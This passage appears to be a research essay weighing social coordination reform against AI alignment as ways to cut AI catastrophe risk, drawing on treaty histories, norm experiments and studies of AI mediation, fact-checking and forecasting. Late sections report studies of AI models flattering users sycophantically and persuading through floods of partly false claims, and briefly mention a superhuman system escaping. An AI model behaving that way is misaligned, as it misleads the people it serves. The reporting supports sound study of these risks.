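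Public health has a well-developed theory about this choice. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995), the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan asked why poorer people keep dying younger even after the diseases that kill them change. In the nineteenth century, overcrowding and dirty water explained much of the difference. Cities improved sanitation and infectious diseases declined, but the gap persisted because of newer risks such as smoking and poor diet. Link and Phelan called social and economic status a "fundamental cause" because it gives people money, knowledge, power and connections, which they can use to protect themselves against whatever the current danger is.

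Phelan and colleagues tested the theory in 2004, in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality*. They reasoned that wealth and education should help people less against a disease that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. They compared more and less preventable causes of death, using records that tracked deaths among 370,930 Americans over nine years. Socioeconomic status predicted deaths from preventable causes more strongly, as the theory implies.

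Removing a particular route from poverty to early death did not break the connection, because new routes opened. That supports the root-cause view in one respect. Schmachtenberger predicts the same pattern for rivalry and catastrophic risk. If countries learned to control AI but remained as hostile as before, they might find another technology to fight over.

But the theory explains why the gap between rich and poor persists, and that gap can persist while everybody lives much longer. Clean water and vaccines saved poor people as well as rich ones, even though poverty remained. Similarly, solving alignment could remove much of the danger without making the world less competitive.

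The 2004 result also suggests a limit to what fixing coordination and culture can do. Money and education protected people best when doctors already knew how to prevent or treat the disease. Good institutions may likewise protect a society from AI mainly when researchers have found alignment methods that those institutions can require companies to use. Until then, institutions would mainly help by delaying the danger.

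Another argument for acting late in the causal chain is practical. People may race for money, national security or glory, and removing one motive leaves the others. But a disaster from misaligned AI requires somebody to build and run an unsafe system, so a reliable safeguard at that stage would work whatever the motive. Diego's best answer is that the safeguard would have to work on every developer, including those who most want to avoid it.

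## Is repairing society harder than aligning AI, and could it be done in time?

Better coordination could reduce AI risk and still be the wrong thing to work on, if it is much harder to achieve than alignment. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which sorts ways of reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate.

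| Kind of strategy | Who has to cooperate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, because one defector can ruin it | Nobody anywhere builds dangerous AI |
| Majority | Most of a large group, such as voters or countries | Most countries punish researchers whose AI does damage |
| Local | One group with enough talent, determination and money | One team builds the first powerful AI and makes it safe |

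Yudkowsky considered strategies that need everyone's cooperation unworkable. If researchers keep building AIs and any one of them could be fatal, he thought, eventually one will be. Strategies that need a majority sometimes work, but they take decades and some luck, and he warned that history books concentrate on the few movements that succeeded. He preferred local strategies because raising $100 million, though difficult, is vastly easier than changing politics worldwide. By the same reasoning, a local effort can speed up a useful technology, but slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping it altogether takes everyone.

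In the same chapter, Yudkowsky treats alignment as a local job, one that a single team can do, only on two assumptions: the first AI to pass some threshold of ability can destroy humanity if it is unsafe, and can protect humanity from later AIs if it is safe. The team then has to succeed once, before anybody else builds an AI to a lower standard. If no AI ever gets far enough ahead to protect everyone, alignment needs a majority too, because most developers have to use safe methods.

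Aligning AI is a more local job than repairing society, but it can also be slow. Yudkowsky wrote that people need about ten years of effort to excel in a field, and he doubted that money could replace that training. He predicted that if a foundation suddenly offered $10 million for alignment research, thousands of scientists would rewrite their grant applications to sound relevant without becoming interested in the problem.

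He has since changed his mind about what to attempt. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* describes his call for a global shutdown of AI, which would count as close to impossible under his 2008 scheme. He doesn't seem to have decided that coordination is easy, but he now thinks that alignment progress and good intentions at AI companies will not prevent a catastrophe once systems are capable enough, and that stopping is therefore the only option.

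He has also lowered his estimate of the cooperation required. In 2021 he thought that buying significant time would take an effort on the scale of the Second World War, and he didn't expect one. He later suggested that something like the First World War might be enough, after Carl Shulman pointed out that advanced AI chips come from a single supply chain that runs through one lithography machine maker, ASML. So the number of people who must cooperate depends on the technology as well as politics. A few governments could restrict AI as long as only a few companies make the necessary equipment.

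### The test of gain-of-function research

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the COVID-19 pandemic to test how well governments coordinate. In a 2022 LessWrong post, he recalled telling people in early 2021 to campaign for better policy on biological risks as practice for AI. He was worried about gain-of-function research that makes a virus more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and few researchers wanted to do these experiments. Soares argued that if governments couldn't agree to ban them even then, they would not restrain AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it and poses a more abstract danger. By 2022 he thought the campaigners had achieved almost nothing.

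The American government had paused some of this research before the pandemic. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021), it stopped federal funding in 2014 for selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required a review of risks and benefits instead.

The United States has also acted since Soares wrote. Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, a newsletter that campaigns against the research, says real progress took 13 years and came from an executive order by President Trump, after a change of leadership at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He says Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* adds that the research has lost much of its funding but remains legal, and that outsiders know little about the experiments in private laboratories. Soares was too pessimistic about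 American funding, but the global ban he had in mind is not close.

Another reason to be careful with this case is that senior American health officials, including Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins, had argued publicly that making a potentially dangerous virus could yield important information. A government that believes this has little reason to ban the work, however good it is at coordinating. Soares could reply that the officials' judgement was itself the problem to fix. But then the case is evidence of how hard it is to change expert opinion, and weaker evidence of whether governments can act together once they agree on a danger.

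The pandemic also produced one of the fastest successes in medical history. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. Developing the vaccine was a local job in Yudkowsky's sense, because a few companies with enough money and talent could do it without first persuading most of the world. The contrast with gain-of-function research supports his distinction.

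### How certain is it that alignment is easier?

Aligning AI may not be like developing a vaccine, though. Scientists had made many vaccines before 2020, but nobody has aligned a system more capable than people. Governments, however, have negotiated binding treaties on dangerous technologies several times. If alignment took 50 years of research, even a slow repair of public institutions might be finished first.

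Nobody has a good estimate of how hard it would be to repair society or to align AI. In McLean's dialogue, Amina admits that she made up the numbers in her old calculation against deep social change. Diego, who is arguing for such change, gives it only two out of ten for tractability.

Completely repairing a society, if that is possible at all, is probably harder than completing alignment. But someone choosing what to work on needs to know how much good a partial success would do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, even a partial reduction in enmity between teams makes the race safer. With a lead of 0.2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent, and reducing it by a fifth lowers the chance to 75 percent.

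Partial progress on alignment may be worth less than partial progress on repairing society. A method that works on today's models but fails on much more capable ones might leave the final risk unchanged, or raise it by making a company overconfident. It might also work well enough to keep AI systems honest while they research a better method. Both outcomes have a reasonable chance, so the comparison depends on how abruptly AI becomes dangerous.

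Some coordination is easier early on. One alignment researcher suggested that agreeing on rules for uses of AI that nobody has started yet is easier than interfering with AI development, which is already under way. People resist giving up what they have more than giving up what they might get later. Another researcher asked whether the same argument would have justified relaxing about alignment decades ago, when society could still have agreed not to develop AI. Society didn't do so, even though agreeing would have been easier then.

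### Treating a heart attack with a diet

Amina's main objection to Diego is that advanced AI may arrive within a couple of years, before society can be repaired. She compares his approach to prescribing a low-fat diet to someone having a heart attack, who needs a defibrillator. In 2008, Yudkowsky rejected a related plan to leave alignment until technology had made people more intelligent, because it would fail catastrophically if AI arrived first. A plan to leave alignment until society is wiser has the same weakness.

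Diego wants some people to work on culture while others work on alignment, much as a hospital can treat heart attacks while a health department discourages smoking. He gives three reasons to think the cultural work could help in time: AI may come much later than Amina expects, culture can change quickly, and technology can make it change even faster.

How much a slow reform could help depends on whose forecast of AI's arrival is right. A reform that began in 2027 and took 23 years would finish in 2050. On Halstead's August forecast, there is about a 10 percent chance that even the automated coder would not have arrived by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would give the reform about an even chance of finishing before AGI, which they define more demandingly. If finishing in time would cut the risk from AI by a tenth, the expected cut would be about 1 percent on the first forecast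 and 5 percent on the second. Those figures are small, but a cheap reform could still be worth having.

As evidence that culture changes fast, Diego cites *Skibidi Toilet*, an animated web series that children all over the world were quoting within months of its appearance in 2023. The example shows how fast the internet can spread a joke. But people have reasons to keep racing and distrusting each other, and habits like these usually take longer to change than a catchphrase takes to learn.

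One reader of the dialogue sided with Amina for this reason, and wished the conversation about culture had started a decade or two earlier. An advocate of new forms of government conceded that better institutions might be very helpful by 2070 but not by 2030.

### From warning to treaty

The Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989, about 14 and a half years after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in June 1974. The United States had already banned the chemicals in most aerosol sprays in 1978. Rich countries were supposed to end production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

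Most of the delay came before governments felt any urgency. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. They had already agreed on a general framework, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, so the negotiators had a starting point.

Nuclear weapons took longer to bring under a treaty. Physicists working on the American bomb warned of an arms race in June 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, almost 25 years later. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Ireland revived the idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. By 1970 five countries had the bomb, and two of them, France and China, did not join the treaty until 1992.

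The treaty still seems to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. American security guarantees to allies and the cost of a weapons programme probably contributed too.

Those two superpowers moved much faster on a smaller measure. They had a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow working by August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither side had to give up any weapons for it, and each could benefit without trusting the other.

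The date a treaty takes effect can also be misleading, because countries may still violate it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors, but soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became part of an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

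The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet government could cheat for almost two decades at little risk. An AI agreement that one side broke in this way might give alignment researchers no extra time, and it could do harm by slowing only the developers who kept it. Negotiating inspections will make an agreement slower to reach, but a quicker agreement without them would not reliably slow AI development.

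### Technologies that people held back

Technologies can also be restrained without treaties. Grace's essay for AI Impacts lists many technologies that people have limited or abandoned despite an incentive to pursue them, including early experiments in genetic engineering. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists largely complied. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safety rules, and the NIH issued guidelines in June 1976.

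That took less than two years, and the researchers organised most of it themselves. They belonged to a small profession, many depended on public grants, and few companies had yet invested in the technology. They also expected to resume most of the work soon. The AI employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement resemble them in some ways, but their employers have raised far more money and have rivals that might not stop.

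Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts has examined geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet for a few billion dollars a year. Many governments could afford this, but none has done it on a large scale. Even research has met resistance. Harvard scientists planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected in February, and the organisers cancelled the flight at the end of March.

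A small group stopped that project in about five weeks because the scientists needed local permission and had promised to listen to an advisory committee. The wider restraint is less secure. Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in 2022 without waiting for anyone to agree. The amounts were too small to matter to the climate, but a single company that went ahead with powerful AI in the same way could make everyone else's restraint pointless.

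Nuclear power, another of Heninger's cases, shows that a country can hold back a technology without affecting its rivals much. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between the late 1970s and 2012, partly because of public fear and partly because reactors had become expensive. France kept building them, and China later built dozens.

### Can experiments make people less hostile?

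Researchers have tested many quick ways of reducing distrust. For the largest trial, which Jan Voelkel and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, academics and practitioners submitted 252 ideas for improving relations between American Democrats and Republicans. The researchers turned 25 of these into short online treatments and randomly assigned more than 32,000 partisans to a treatment or a comparison group. One treatment was a beer advertisement in which strangers with opposing views build something together before learning what they disagree about.

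Nearly all the treatments reduced hostility towards the other party, the best by about ten points on a 100-point scale. The most successful showed sympathetic people with different politics or emphasised an identity that both sides shared. Fewer treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and the most effective of these often corrected mistaken beliefs about what the other side wanted. The effects on hostility had shrunk two weeks later.

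In 2025, Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood combined results for 77 treatments for the same problem from 25 earlier studies. They found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. They then ran two large experiments in which they gave people several treatments at once or repeated the treatments over time. Neither approach made the improvement much larger or longer-lasting.

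In surveys, Americans' average rating of the opposing party fell from about 48 out of 100 in the late 1970s to about 20 in 2020, or roughly two-thirds of a point a year. An average treatment's 5.4-point gain therefore reverses about eight years of decline, but the effect lasts less than two weeks. The internet lets researchers deliver the treatment to millions of people almost immediately, which is some support for Diego's point about technology, but faster delivery doesn't make the effect last longer.

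Warmer feelings may also change less than hoped. In earlier experiments, published in 2023, Voelkel and colleagues reduced hostility between partisans without reducing their support for undemocratic practices. Someone who hopes to slow AI by making Americans and Chinese people like each other would need evidence, which these experiments don't provide, that the feeling lasts and that it affects what their governments do.

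### How large a minority can change a norm?

Damon Centola and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2018. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, members paired off, saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name as their partner did, earning money if they matched. Each group soon settled on a name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to push for a different name and who made up between 15 and 35 percent of the group.

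Minorities below about 25 percent almost always failed. At or above that size, they usually converted most or all of the others, and in one case a single extra person seems to have made the difference. Paying people two or three times as much for matching did not keep the old name in use. The experiment lasted for dozens of short rounds, so it doesn't show whether a new norm would last for years.

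A quarter of American adults is roughly 65 million people, while a quarter of the 30,000 capabilities researchers in Linch's rough count is 7,500. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have already signed "Pacing the Frontier". If a quarter of a group is enough to change its norms, a norm of caution could be within reach at AI companies.

However, nobody loses anything by calling a face by a different name once the others do, whereas a cautious developer may lose the race. With the original payoffs, no minority can tip the group. If developers get only 2.5 for rushing past a cautious rival, a tipping point does exist. Let p be the share of cautious developers, and suppose each deals with the others at random. Caution pays 1 + 2p on average and rushing pays 2 + 0.5p, so caution becomes the better choice when

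p > 2/3.

Under the same simple rule, the naming game would tip at one half, but Centola's minorities tipped it with a quarter of the group. The real threshold for caution might therefore be below two-thirds, though probably still higher than the threshold for names.

In 2021, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler ran an experiment in which participants gradually came to prefer a new behaviour but paid a penalty for differing from the group. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm. Many groups kept it even when most members would have been better off changing. Participants who could set the penalty themselves tended to set it too high. Helping participants reach a common understanding of the benefits of change allowed most groups to switch. This was a new test with a different design from Centola's, and it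 suggests that his 25 percent threshold is specific to his game rather than a general law.

### Teaching people to reason better

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is perhaps the closest thing to a trial of repairing society to make AI safer. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in Berkeley in 2012 to teach people to think more clearly. Its workshops lasted four or five days and covered techniques such as imagining in advance how a plan would fail. The founders hoped that people who reasoned better would do more good in general, and several thought some of those people would end up reducing the risk from AI.

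By the end of 2016 Salamon had announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. She thought alignment researchers especially needed good judgement because the field was still young and had no settled methods. CFAR and MIRI then ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, and CFAR became partly a way to find and train recruits.

CFAR found it hard to show that its general teaching worked. It surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and reported modest improvements in measures such as life satisfaction. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who pay to spend several days on self-improvement may well have improved without the workshop. Greater life satisfaction also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions about AI.

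The founders' own judgements are mixed. In 2022 Salamon wrote a post, which she described as low-quality thoughts, about why CFAR had not made more progress towards an effective art of rationality. That year Smith argued that fear of an AI catastrophe had become unhealthy for many people in the community around CFAR and was distorting how they thought. If he is right, urgency makes good reasoning more valuable but can also damage it. CFAR stopped its regular workshops for about five years and announced new pilot workshops in 2025.

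In roughly its first eight years, CFAR taught somewhat more than a thousand people, far too few to change a national culture. It may have helped alignment more by bringing a few dozen of those people into the field. That benefit would have come through recruitment, and a programme that taught promising people about alignment might have achieved it more cheaply.

### How the lags compare

Surveys can show how long broad cultural changes take. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996, and it first found majority support in 2011. This is among the fastest large changes of opinion that pollsters have recorded, and it followed decades of campaigning. Smoking declined more slowly. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the government warned that smoking harms health, and the share did not halve until about 2005.

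Trust is perhaps the most relevant case, and the least encouraging. In 1964, 77 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, according to the Pew Research Center. The share was 36 percent in 1974, after Vietnam and Watergate, and 22 percent in 2024. Trust rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the increase disappeared within a few years.

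| Change | Starting point | First real effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow restraint** | | | |
| Swedish geoengineering flight | Objection, February 2021 | Flight called off, March 2021 | About 5 weeks |
| US–Soviet hotline | Missile crisis, October 1962 | Link working, August 1963 | 10 months |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Scientists' appeal, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 2 years |
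| Montreal Protocol | Scientific warning, June 1974 | In force, January 1989 | 14.5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Physicists' warning, June 1945 | In force, March 1970 | Almost 25 years |
| **Broad cultural change** | | | |
| Support for same-sex marriage | 27% in 1996 | Majority in 2011 | 15 years |
| Smoking in the United States | Health warning, 1964 | Rate halved, about 2005 | About 40 years |
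| Trust in the US government | Collapse by 1974 | No lasting recovery | More than 50 years so far |

The two groups overlap in how long they took. The Montreal Protocol took nearly as long as the change in opinion on same-sex marriage, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer. The cases that finished within two years involved few parties, who either gave up little or expected to resume what they had paused soon. A limited inspection agreement between a handful of AI developers might fit that description. A treaty that stopped two superpowers from building their most valuable technology would be more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless an accident built support for restricting AI as the ozone hole did for restricting CFCs.

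If an automated coder arrives by 2030, only changes that take three years or less would come in time, but every broad change in the table took at least 15 years.

Yudkowsky's warning about history books also applies to the table, which omits failed attempts because they have no lag to record. For example, governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspections.

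## Could AI tools speed up the repair of coordination and public reasoning?

Every broad cultural change in the previous comparison took at least 15 years, but none had help from AI. In the LessWrong post *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* (2025), Raymond Douglas suggests that AI could make such changes much faster. He argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, they will have coordinated badly, steered their institutions badly or misunderstood the danger. A society that avoided these failures reliably enough could largely eliminate the existential risks that people create, perhaps forever. More advanced AI would increase the danger but could also help societies reach that point.

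Douglas likes this strategy partly because people can build many of the tools without anyone's permission, and because a society that reasons better should see the value of improving further. One difficulty he lists is that some people would accept a serious risk of misaligned AI if the AI might cure a dying relative. Another is that governments may need more power to prevent misuse, and voters would then need more control over governments to avoid a permanent dictatorship.

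One commenter doubted that the threshold exists, because a society can never finish improving how it reasons and coordinates. Douglas agreed and said a more feasible goal is a tipping point beyond which a society can keep solving new problems as they appear. That goal is more plausible but less reassuring, because a society past the tipping point could still face a problem it is too slow to solve.

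Douglas also compared aligning AI with making institutions do what they should, and said people had not fully managed the latter. Another commenter thought institutions were doing rather well. The commenter's example was the Federal Reserve, which pursues high employment and stable prices within legal and ethical limits when Congress asks it to. The commenter would expect less from an AI with the same powers, but still thought institutions might be harder to fix than AI, because nobody can copy an institution for testing or retrain it like a model.

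### What the tools would do

Qureshi's 80,000 Hours profile, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, describes tools for working out what is true and tools for helping groups act together. Much of it draws on work by Forethought, a research organisation that has published design sketches for such tools.

| Tool | How it could yield time | Who would have to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | People believe sound warnings sooner, so safety work starts earlier | Much of the public, or a few regulators |
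| Forecasting | Governments and funders prepare before a danger arrives | A few officials, funders and companies |
| Negotiation | Rivals find an agreement to slow down sooner | A few negotiators |
| Verification | Rivals can trust an agreement, so it lasts longer | Inspectors and the parties they inspect |

Tools for fact-checking and forecasting would mainly add effective time, while tools for negotiation and verification could add calendar time. Qureshi imagines software that simulates thousands of hours of bargaining to find a deal that people would have missed. Verification could use "structured transparency", which lets an inspector detect one specified threat, such as a secret weapons programme, without learning much else. Inspections of AI companies would need something similar.

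The original payoff table illustrates why verification matters. Each developer gains 1 point by rushing, so if inspectors catch a proportion d of violations, the penalty F has to satisfy

d × F > 1.

The penalty must be more than 5 points if inspectors catch 20 percent of violations, but 1.25 points is enough if they catch 80 percent. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on the milder penalty.

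Only a handful of projects are building these tools, according to Qureshi, who would like a few hundred more people to join them. Forethought's researchers are keener on a large expansion. Companies may build some of the tools anyway, because traders will pay for financial forecasts, but forecasting the effects of a policy is less profitable. Useful products can also arrive long after the technology behind them. The mRNA technology in COVID-19 vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines did not appear until late 2020.

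### AI as a mediator

The best-known experiment on AI and group agreement tested the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built from two language models and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran the studies with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted possible group statements, the other predicted how each member would rank them, and the system picked one through a simulated election. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

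In a separate comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive but weren't professionals.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves it by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together, which suggests that the mediation caused the increase. A human mediator might have had the same effect, since opinions also converged in rounds where the human's statement beat the AI's.

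The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, but views on Brexit did not change. A dispute between rival governments over AI is probably more like Brexit than like the prison question.

This kind of mediation could save a lot of time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an American consultation on who should receive kidney transplants, which produced a widely praised formula but took 20 years. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds and could in principle consider the opinions of very large groups. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and return to the discussion, so their attention limits how far the method can grow. In a study described in *The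 Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were also less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate, especially if they already distrusted AI.

Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system designed to produce consensus can interfere with people's freedom to reason for themselves. A group can agree on something false, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts.

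Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by giving groups a task with a correct answer. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information the others lacked, and each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to pool what it knew. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. Fifty-two of the 92 groups with AI (57 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without it (33 percent).

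A second set of experiments was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide $7,200 among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them. Participants said the AI made the discussion more inclusive, although a few people dominated as much as before. The AI also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which this happened.

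The hiring groups failed mostly because members did not share what they knew, and a facilitator could get them to share it. The donors disagreed about which causes deserved the money, which more discussion might never settle. Parisi and colleagues also used smaller, faster models and gave each group only five minutes. Rival AI companies have both kinds of problem, because they withhold safety results from each other and each wants to win. AI facilitators seem more likely to help with sharing results than with the rivalry.

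Evidence that conversations with AI make people less hostile is also limited. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared chats with language models to deliberative polls, in which people study an issue and discuss it together. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chats did not. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which a six-minute chat moderated some Americans' views on aid to Ukraine. Part of this effect remained a month later, but the chat only modestly reduced dislike of the other side. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI that suggests more constructive wording can make a political argument more pleasant without changing anyone's policy views.

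### Correcting falsehoods at scale

A commenter on Douglas's post thought Community Notes was probably the most successful recent tool for improving public reasoning. Users of the social network X propose notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The original system used a fairly simple algorithm and no language models.

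Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had spread similarly up to that point but received none. After a note appeared, new reposts dropped by 46 percent and new views by 13.5 percent. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 12 percent and views by 5.5 percent, because the notes usually came late.

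Only about 17 percent of the posts received a note. If those posts were shared about as much as the rest, notes reduced reposts across all the posts by about 2 percent. Estimates also vary a lot. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis that found notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61 percent, and another, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement.

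AI could help most by writing notes sooner. The figures from Slaughter and colleagues imply that only about a quarter of a typical post's reposts would have come after its note appeared. If every note appeared at the same time as its post and worked as well as notes do now, the lifetime reduction in reposts could rise from 12 percent towards 46 percent.

X now allows AI systems to propose Community Notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes one that ran for three months and published 1,614 notes. Among people who rated every note on the same post, the AI's notes scored higher than human ones. In February 2026, X began having its model Grok draft notes that contributors then help to revise, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). A September evaluation, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), found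 that AI writers increased the speed of notes and the number that X displayed, while people still decided which ones to show.

Faster notes may still do little to stop people from posting misleading claims in the future. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) examined what people posted after receiving a correction between 2022 and 2024, and found that they did not become detectably less likely to mislead others. A note on a false claim about an AI accident might stop some people from sharing it, but the person who posted it would probably be just as likely to post a false claim about the next accident.

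### Forecasting the danger

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. The test uses a version of the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. After adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

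A good forecast could buy a lot of time if decision makers believed it. In the earlier example from Binder's model, underestimating the transition risk made a planner launch about 23 years too early. But superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, so an AI that only matches them may give poor warnings about AI. Nobody can check its record on events that have never happened, such as the escape of a superhuman system. Governments, and companies that want to launch, could therefore dismiss a frightening forecast.

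### Persuasion and flattery

The same models can also make public reasoning worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. AI changed people's views on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed.

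In the final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI seems to persuade by making many claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart. A person who spent two minutes checking each claim would need over an hour to check a typical 14-minute conversation. An AI fact-checker would be faster, but it has to be accurate, whereas a persuader only has to make many claims.

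When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation is therefore unlikely to transform anyone's politics, which weakens the hope that AI could quickly create a lasting culture of caution. Still, the effect was more durable than that of most online treatments for partisan hostility, and repeated conversations might do more. AI companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, and they could use that power in debates about regulating AI, where their own profits are at stake.

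AI advisers can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering advice about a personal conflict made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A minister who consulted such a model about a rival country could likewise become more certain of being right.

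### Would AI repeat the internet's failure?

One of Douglas's critics said that in 1980 he would have expected the internet to improve coordination far more than the language models of 2025 would, yet the internet made some things better and others worse. Another commenter remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative, and blamed the change on companies that measured engagement and found that rage increased it.

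Douglas also expects current models to have mixed effects, but he thinks AI has some advantages. The head of an AI company is more likely to worry about causing human extinction than the head of a social network is to worry about harming society. Few companies control the leading models, so those companies may be easier to influence. Much of the benefit could come from helping a small number of powerful people understand their situation and coordinate.

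The first two advantages depend on companies resisting commercial pressure. Cheng's experiments suggest that companies have a reason to make AI tools that flatter users, much as social networks had a reason to promote anger.

### Could better tools strengthen hostile groups?

Another reader asked why these tools wouldn't produce a few factions that are each peaceful and well coordinated internally but wrong about something important and hostile to one another. A commenter on *Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs*, a related LessWrong post, makes the same point about religion, saying that people could use better coordination to spread their faith by force.

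Qureshi replies that malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings or failures to find a better deal. Giving many people access to the tools would also make it harder for one group to dominate. But a race can start without malice. In the original payoff table, both developers rush although neither wants to hurt anyone. Giving each a brilliant private adviser would only help it rush more effectively. The safest tools are probably those that rivals have to use together, such as a shared inspection system.

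Building any of these tools might also bring AGI closer by attracting investment or advancing dangerous skills such as planning. Qureshi thinks this effect would be tiny compared with that of the billions of dollars already going into AGI, and prefers fact-checkers to tools that depend on strategic planning or persuasion.

### Will the tools arrive before the danger?

An AI that could negotiate better than the best diplomats might arrive only shortly before AI that is dangerous. Suppose G is the number of years between the two, and L is the number of years that governments take to adopt the negotiating tool. The time left to use it is

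G − L.

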